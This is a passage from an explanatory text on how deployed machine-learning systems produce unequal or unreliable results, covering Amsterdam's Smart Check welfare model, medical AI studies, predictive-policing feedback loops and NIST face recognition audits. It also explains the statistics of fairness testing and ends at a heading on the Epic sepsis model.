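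This worked on the test applications. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants had already grown, and the city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women. The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about the system in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included this claim in September 2025, two years after the system went out of use.

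The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The system also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

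#### What the threshold explains

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. If half the training cases were worth investigating, a calibrated score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and the true rate may be different. Reweighting by nationality wouldn't have fixed this, because in the example above it leaves the overall share of cases worth investigating at 52.5%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

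The reversal of the nationality gap is harder to explain. A different threshold can change the size of a gap, and could reverse it if one group has more middling scores and the other has more high scores, but there is no direct evidence that this happened here.

A lower base rate doesn't explain the pilot's result either. The figures for the first model imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch cases in those data were worth investigating. If the corrected model wrongly flagged the same share of everyone in each group, then among people with nothing to investigate, its rate of wrong flags must have been about 30% higher for non-Dutch people, because they were a smaller share of their group. Nearly all ordinary applicants have nothing to investigate, so that difference should have produced a gap against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found a gap against Dutch applicants.

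Several explanations remain. The correction may have overshot if the link between nationality and the label was weaker in 2023 than in the older data, but that wouldn't explain the gap against women, because the city hadn't corrected for sex. The applicants may have changed, or different staff may have judged "investigation worthy" differently. Chance is another possible explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the system wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, which could easily happen by chance. If it wrongly flagged 240 men, the same percentage difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

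The available data aren't enough to settle this, partly because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals for eight ways of dividing applicants. These totals don't show how the system treated groups such as migrant women, a gap that the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned about before the pilot. The city also couldn't reproduce its original division into training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from its own published report by more than rounding. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced them, which would mean there are no human results from the same months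 for comparison.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from early on, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased.

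The city was probably right to stop, because the main justification for the model was that it would find more errors with fewer investigations, and it did neither. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of investigations, but the city would have needed another trial to learn whether the gaps also shrank. The city has promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

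## How users, institutions and feedback change a model's results

Smart Check sent the applications it flagged straight to investigators. In most systems, someone reads the output first and decides what to do with it, so the result depends on that person as well as the model. That decision often becomes part of the data that developers use to train the next version.

### Using a chatbot to judge symptoms

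*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

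The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four arms. People in three arms used a language model, while those in the fourth used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each arm produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
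| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model.

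Information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they relied on what a participant told them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of them added symptoms later. Participants' final answers then included a relevant condition at most half as often as the conversations did. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were right, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed afterward, which is only slightly better than picking suggestions at random.

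The models were partly at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Exam scores did not predict these problems. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, but fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients did not predict the problems much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

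The models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but higher exam scores are not evidence of this, because the 2024 models could already give most of the correct answers.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Working conditions can stop an accurate model from giving a result. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to 10 weeks to read them. Google's model detected signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed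 and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

The developers designed the model to reject images below a certain quality instead of giving an unreliable result. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary. They also lost time retaking photographs, and slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

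A quality threshold of this kind can create a gap between groups even if the model is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose the model rejects 5% of images at a well-lit city clinic and 30% at a rural one. Rural patients are then six times as likely to have to travel, and they probably also live farther from a specialist. Comparing accuracy on the accepted images would not reveal this gap.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the referral rule during the study. An eye specialist began reviewing each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before the patient had to travel, which reduced unnecessary trips without any change to the model.

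A model that screens for diabetic retinopathy did well in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study partly funded by Google, followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and the false positive rates were almost identical. However, 31.5% of patients were referred because of disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable image, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of those referrals were needed.

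### A clinical tool in Kenya

A tool's benefit can also depend on how an institution introduces it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks a clinician's notes during each visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow it. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

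*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the automatic version over almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

In the first month, clinicians had training but little further support. Those with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those without it would have, even though Penda judged most of the alerts good. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how their share of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it. The table shows how much lower the error rate was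 for clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be chance in the first month but not afterward, and Korom and colleagues take the difference as evidence for active support. However, Penda had also fixed a serious delay during the first month, bringing the average response time below three seconds, and had adjusted the alerts. Clinicians also had more practice in the later period. The study can't separate these causes, although they all concern how people used the model, and the model itself stayed the same.

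The doctors based their ratings on records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

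*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of the tool at Penda, in which 103 clinicians received no additional incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans received better ratings in the AI group.

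This result doesn't prove that the tool fails without active support. The trial measured a different outcome from the earlier study, and the researchers chose its size to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their estimate of the tool's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool could still have a modest benefit. But the large fall in errors on paper did not lead to a large fall in failed treatments.

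### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these responses justified. The main problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians rejected good advice.

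Over-reliance, or following wrong advice, is the opposite problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Experience reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, so an expert reviewer is only a partial safeguard.

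Both problems affect fairness if people trust the model more for one group than for another. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both group A and group B, and a reviewer can cancel flags. If the reviewer cancels 60% of the wrong flags in group A but only 20% in group B, the false positive rates after review are 4% and 8%, so the reviewer has created a gap that the model didn't have. Review can also close a gap. If the model wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in group A and 10% in group B, and the reviewer cancels 20% of those flags in group A and 60% in group B, both rates end up at 4%.

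In an online experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict whether real defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some participants a risk score. Those participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. The participants were not judges, so the size of the effect could be different in court.

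The second pattern appeared among trained staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that following the county's risk model alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated. The workers' actual decisions produced a 9-point gap. In interviews, they described looking at the whole case and allowing for what the model couldn't take into account. A smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows the truth about every case. Together, the two studies show that knowing a human makes the final decision isn't enough to predict whether a gap will grow or shrink. An institution has to compare the errors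 before and after human review, including when police officers check face matches.

### Decisions that shape the next training set

Decisions also affect which data developers see next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes software that sends police to places with a lot of recorded crime. Officers record the crimes they discover there, and these records go back into the software.

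Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. The police want to send patrols in proportion to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. They start with an even split. After each round, they divide the next round's patrols in proportion to the crimes that officers have just discovered. If each patrol discovers exactly the average number of crimes, B's share changes as follows:

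| Rounds of new data | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 72.2% |
| 20 | 87.1% |
| 50 | 99.2% |

The first round gives the right answer because both districts have the same number of patrols. In the second round, B has slightly more crime and slightly more patrols, and the software treats the whole difference in discovered crime as a difference in actual crime. It repeats this mistake in every later round. By the end, A has almost no patrols, so it produces almost no new data that could correct the error.

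Ensign and colleagues prove that patrols also end up entirely in B if one officer goes out each day and the software keeps all its old records, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, B's share would typically take more than 50 years to reach 56%. Patrols concentrate in B faster when the software discards old data, as commercial software often does. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the software does not learn to divide patrols equally. A district that starts with 60 of the first 100 records because police used to patrol it more will probably keep about 60% of the patrols.

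The paper's correction keeps each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If 80% of patrols go to B, the software uses 20% of the crimes discovered in B and 80% of those discovered in A. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols, and B's share in the example stays near 52.4%.

The researchers simulated this with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It ended up with all of them without the correction, but its share settled near that figure when the correction was applied. Filtering the inputs in the same way also helped PredPol, a commercial program, although its predictions remained noisy.

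Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because police learn of them regardless of where they patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is uneven and that their correction might therefore fail. The correction also can't help if officers in one district record offenses that officers in another would ignore, which is a form of label bias.

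Lenders and employers have a similar problem, because they learn only about the people they accept. A lender will find out from missed payments if its model wrongly rates a group as safe, but if the model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender makes no loans to that group and never sees that its members would have repaid. Mistakes against a group can therefore last longer than mistakes in its favor. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject and use their results in the next round of training.

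### Predictions that change the outcome

In the policing example, the patrols change what the police observe but not how much crime there is. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *Performative Prediction*, in a paper of that name. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution uses a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

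θ_stable = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

Suppose a lender predicts the default rate for a group of borrowers and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so that

actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the lender predicts a default rate of 5%, 7.5% of borrowers default. After it retrains and predicts 7.5%, the actual rate rises to 8.75%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at a stable point of 10%, where the actual rate is also 10%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. In this example, the multiplier has to be below 1. At 1.2, predictions and defaults would rise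 with every round until everyone defaulted.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.09, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the lender always predicted 0%, 5% of borrowers would default and the average squared error would be 0.05. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

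Stability can also hide unfairness. Suppose borrowers in group B have less savings, so the multiplier for them is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Their stable default rate is 25%, although both groups would default at a rate of 5% if the lender predicted 0%. The model would pass a calibration test, since 10% of group A and 25% of group B do default. An auditor who looked only at predictions and outcomes would conclude that group B was riskier to begin with. To find out how much of the gap comes from the interest rates, the lender would have to vary the rates and compare the results.

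### Fair parts that combine unfairly

People usually deal with several systems, and checking each one separately can miss how they interact. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento use a definition of fairness that requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. They show that systems that each meet this definition may not meet it when combined.

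One example is advertisers who compete for the same space on a web page. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to every qualified person, while a shop that sells baby products reasonably bids more for new parents, who need its products. If the shop wins the space 60% of the time for new parents and 10% of the time for everyone else, new parents see the job advertisement 40% of the time and other qualified people see it 90% of the time. Neither advertiser has treated anyone unfairly by its own standard. To close the gap, the website would have to change how it allocates space, for example by reserving some of it for job advertisements.

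Successive tests can produce unequal results overall even when each test has equal pass rates across groups. Suppose an employer uses two tests, and half of each group passes each test. In group A, the same people pass both, so half of the group gets through. In group B, the results of the two tests are unrelated, so only a quarter gets through. An audit of either test alone would miss this difference, so the employer has to measure the pass rate for the whole process.

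### Rejection by every institution

An applicant wrongly rejected by one institution can usually apply to another, but this helps less if every institution uses the same model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they use the same model and threshold and see the same application, all five reject the same 10%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference by checking its own results.

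A gap in error rates between groups also matters more when rejected applicants have nowhere else to apply. If five employers each wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants from group B, and their errors were independent, about three in 10,000 of those applicants would be rejected by all five. If the employers shared one model, 2,000 in 10,000 would be.

Real employers fall between these two extremes, because they look at similar information and make some of the same mistakes even without a shared model. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial models for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found that every available model misjudged some of the same cases. When a model improved, it mostly improved on cases that another model already got right. Buying from a different company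 may therefore help less than an institution expects. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people.

A shared model can also hurt the institutions that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two employers can hire weaker applicants overall when both use the same ranking, even if that ranking is more accurate than the separate judgments it replaced. When the employers rank applicants separately, one may still rank highly a good applicant whom the other underrates.

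When institutions share a model, a single correction reaches all of them, but someone has to notice the error first, and each institution sees only its own rejections. An appeal to a person who hasn't seen the model's score is a simpler safeguard, because that person's mistakes are less likely to match the model's.

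## How robustness and fairness are tested

Developers can find many faults before people use a system through disaggregated evaluation, which means running the model on cases with known answers and reporting the results separately for each group or condition. This requires only a labeled test set and a record of each case's group or condition. Some faults appear only in use, such as reviewers canceling fewer wrong flags for one group than for another.

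### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of audit widely known. They tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets mostly showed lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The table shows how often two of the products were wrong.

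| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |

Breaking the results down by sex or skin tone alone would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was about 11% for all women and 13% for all darker-skinned people. The overall error rate also depended on who was in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one of the older sets, and with that set's mix of groups, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2%.

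A year later, a follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon, which was not in the first audit, had a rate of 31.4%. Publishing the results probably pushed the companies to improve, but they also knew which photographs the auditors would use.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

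The British police software recognizes people by comparing photographs, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to the frequent use of audits of sex-guessing software as evidence about face recognition. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from American police, visa, immigration and border records.

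The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. The rate of false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men.

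Several algorithms developed in China did not fit this pattern. Their false positive rates for East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than for White faces. In 2022 NIST reported that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans. This is good evidence that training data matter, because if East Asian faces were just harder to tell apart, Chinese algorithms should have trouble with them too. The evidence is indirect, though, because Grother and colleagues used a developer's location as a stand-in for the faces in its training data and did not retrain any algorithm on a different mix.

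The ranking of groups by error rate can also depend on the type of photograph. In police mugshots, which follow a standard for lighting and pose, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photographs, which officers take quickly, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An audit based only on mugshots would therefore have given the wrong ranking for a border crossing.

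The gaps persisted in NIST's latest results for algorithms that compare two photographs, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates how large they can be. At a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about

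- 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20–35,
- 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and
- 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

A buyer who relied on the nominal rate would have been wrong about all three groups. One likely reason is how testers pair photographs. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing people at random.

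#### Searching a database

Small false match rates matter more when the software compares one photograph with a whole database. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that error rates for comparing two photographs are low in absolute terms. But, as in the police searches, they add up over a large database. If the comparisons are independent and false matches are rare, then for a person who isn't in the database,

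chance of a false match ≈ sum over groups of (false match rate with that group × number of people from that group in the database)

NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and nobody matches a person of the other sex. A search for a woman then has about a 20% chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women are the minority.

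Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that real searches produced a false match about 1 time in 1,300 for Eastern European men and 1 time in 16 for East Asian women. NIST's test database held 5.5 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, which is far too small a difference to explain false match rates about 80 times apart.

Some search algorithms avoid most of this problem. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so a buyer doesn't necessarily have to choose between equity and accuracy.

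#### Choosing a summary measure

Regulators and buyers often want one number for fairness, but different summaries can rank the same products differently. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several, including the worst group's false match rate divided by the best group's, and the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. Suppose two algorithms have these false match rates per 100,000 comparisons:

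| | Four groups' rates | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 1.68 |
| Algorithm 2 | 4, 4, 4, 9 | 2.3 | 1.84 |

Algorithm 2 is fairer by the first measure and algorithm 1 by the second. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable. Publishing every group's rate avoids this problem, and here it would show that the two worst-served groups have similar rates.

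The ranking also depends on the use case. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reports that the ranking in NIST's tests of age-estimation software changes with the ages and groups that matter most, the image resolution and the threshold. These products seem to be getting fairer. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the gaps between groups were falling among the newest products in May 2026.

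NIST's demographic tests are a limited guide to real use. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or images from the internet. NIST also lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a substitute and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration, such as the UK and the United States. It advises operators to test their own system before using it and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

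### How many people a test needs

NIST can compare small groups because it has millions of photographs. Most auditors have far fewer cases, and chance then becomes a serious problem. If a test on n people finds an error rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's error rate is 10%, testing it on 100 people gives a margin of error of ±5.9 percentage points, and testing it on 10,000 gives ±0.6. Comparing two groups takes more people, since both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 12%, an auditor needs about 3,800 people from each group.

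Only people who have the condition count toward a false negative rate. A sample of 1,000 people from a group with a base rate of 7% includes only 70 of them. If the model misses 10% of those 70, the margin of error for the false negative rate is ±7 percentage points.

The margin-of-error formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The auditor can instead find the highest true error rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors in n trials. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a test with no errors in 3,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%. Showing that a false match rate is below 1 in 33,000 would take about 100,000 independent comparisons without an error. Comparing everyone in a small sample with everyone else doesn't provide these, because the comparisons aren't independent. A hundred people make 4,950 pairs,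 but one person with an easily confused face appears in 99 of them.

Testing combinations of traits leaves fewer people in each group. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups, so a balanced test of 10,000 people has 200 in each, and the margin of error at a 10% error rate is ±4.2 points. Even if the model had the same 10% error rate for everyone, the best and worst of the 50 groups would typically differ by more than 9 points by chance. An auditor who searches many groups and finds a bad result in one should therefore retest the model on new people from that group before drawing conclusions.

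A random sample makes small groups even harder to assess. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Portuguese hate speech filter. Brazilian posts would dominate a random sample from social media, leaving too few from Angola or Mozambique to reveal a problem. The filter could also fail in Portugal, because the ordinary word for a queue there is a slur in Brazil. The auditor should therefore choose how many cases to collect from each group, then weight each group's results by its population share to estimate overall performance.

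### What a gap between groups means

Pfohl and colleagues show that a large test can find a gap in error rates between two groups even when the model has learned equally well about both. Suppose 5% of patients with clear records and 40% of patients with borderline records have a disease, and nothing else in the records helps to tell who has it. Predicting "healthy" for everyone then produces the fewest errors, and it is wrong for 5% of the clear cases and 40% of the borderline ones. If borderline cases make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B, the error rates are 12% and 26%. More training data on group B wouldn't narrow this gap, but a new blood test might.

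Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The auditor reweights the whole population until it matches group B in some chosen respect, then calculates

remaining gap = error rate in group B − error rate in the reweighted population

In the example, a population with 60% borderline cases also has an error rate of 26%, so the remaining gap is zero and the mix of cases explains the difference. But what the auditor should match depends on how the groups differ. The first two rows below assume that the model doesn't use group membership as an input.

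| How the groups differ | What to match |
|---|---|
| They have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | Inputs |
| They have different base rates, but the condition looks the same | True outcomes |
| The same inputs mean different risks for some other reason | Risk scores, if the model is the best possible for each group |

Usually nobody knows for certain which row applies, but if a gap remains after matching on inputs, the first row is probably wrong. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs explained much of the variation in how well a model predicted income, but generally not the variation in how well it predicted public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

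A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose the model in the example wrongly predicted disease for every borderline case. Its error rates would be 16% in group A and 38% in group B, and matching on inputs would again leave no gap. The auditor would attribute the difference in error rates to the mix of cases, although a better model could reduce the errors in both groups.

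Both kinds of comparison also assume that the test data represent the target population. Suppose investigators record more cases from one group, especially when they already suspect the person. A model could then be calibrated for every group in the records but not in the population. An auditor can't detect this from the records alone and has to find out how cases got into them.

Even if a gap in accuracy has an innocent explanation, the patients in group B still receive more wrong answers, so a hospital may decide not to use the model for borderline cases.

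### Tests with new data

One way to test a model on new data is to build a second test set the same way as the first. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The accuracy of ImageNet-trained models is typically about 12 points lower on the new set, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

The drop in accuracy on the new test probably came from small differences in how people had selected the images, not from overfitting. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their results on the old images, so if overfitting were the cause, recent gains on the old test should have shrunk or disappeared on the new one. But models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

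*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports similar results for SQuAD, which tests how well models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Models showed no sign of overfitting when tested on new questions from Wikipedia, but their scores fell on questions about other kinds of text. In the 2020 paper on this experiment, the average drop was 3.8 points for newspaper articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews.

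Developers can also make a harder test from existing data by splitting it differently. A random split puts images from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model that relies on a shortcut, like the pneumonia model, can still score well. WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, instead keeps whole hospitals, cameras or time periods out of training. In its tumor detection task, accuracy was about 93% on new images from the training hospitals and 70% on images from a hospital excluded from training.

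Splitting test data by time reveals other failures. Grother describes a test in which a Clearview AI algorithm searched for people in a database of 1.6 million using photographs taken ten years later. Among those first photographed as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys. Accuracy was best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. A test using two photographs from the same year would not have revealed this.

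Stress tests deliberately change the inputs. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at five levels of severity. These tests are easy to run and show which change caused a failure, but they cover only the changes that someone thought to include. They may also be poor predictors of how a model handles natural shifts. Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 image models in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial corruptions gave little or no robustness to natural changes in the images.

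### Predicting accuracy on new data

Miller tested more than 100,000 models under more than 60 distribution shifts. In most cases, plotting accuracy on new data against benchmark accuracy gave nearly a straight line, and this pattern held across model designs, training methods and amounts of training data. For example, if the line has a slope of 1.1 and a model with 76% accuracy on the benchmark gets 64% on the new data, a model with 80% on the benchmark should get about 68%. When the pattern holds, a buyer can use benchmark scores alone to pick the better model, but not to predict how well it will work.

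The relation is weaker for some shifts, including the tumor images in WILDS and some artificial corruptions. It can reverse if models raise their benchmark scores by using a shortcut. In the earlier bird example, using the background raised accuracy from 92% to 96% on the training distribution but lowered it from 92% to 71% on birds in unusual places.

Average accuracy over a test set can hide this reversal. Suppose a tenth of the birds in a new test set are in unusual places. The model that uses the background is right on 94.4% of the images, compared with 92% for the model that ignores it, so the better benchmark score still seems to predict better results. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in widely used tests of distribution shift. In some, models with higher benchmark accuracy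 did worse on a subset containing more than half of the test examples.

Noisy labels are another cause. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that mislabeled training examples can reverse the relation when the data contain many irrelevant features. A buyer can reasonably use the benchmark to make a shortlist, but should then test the shortlisted models on local data, including a separate check of unusual cases.

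### The outside evaluation of the Epic sepsis model

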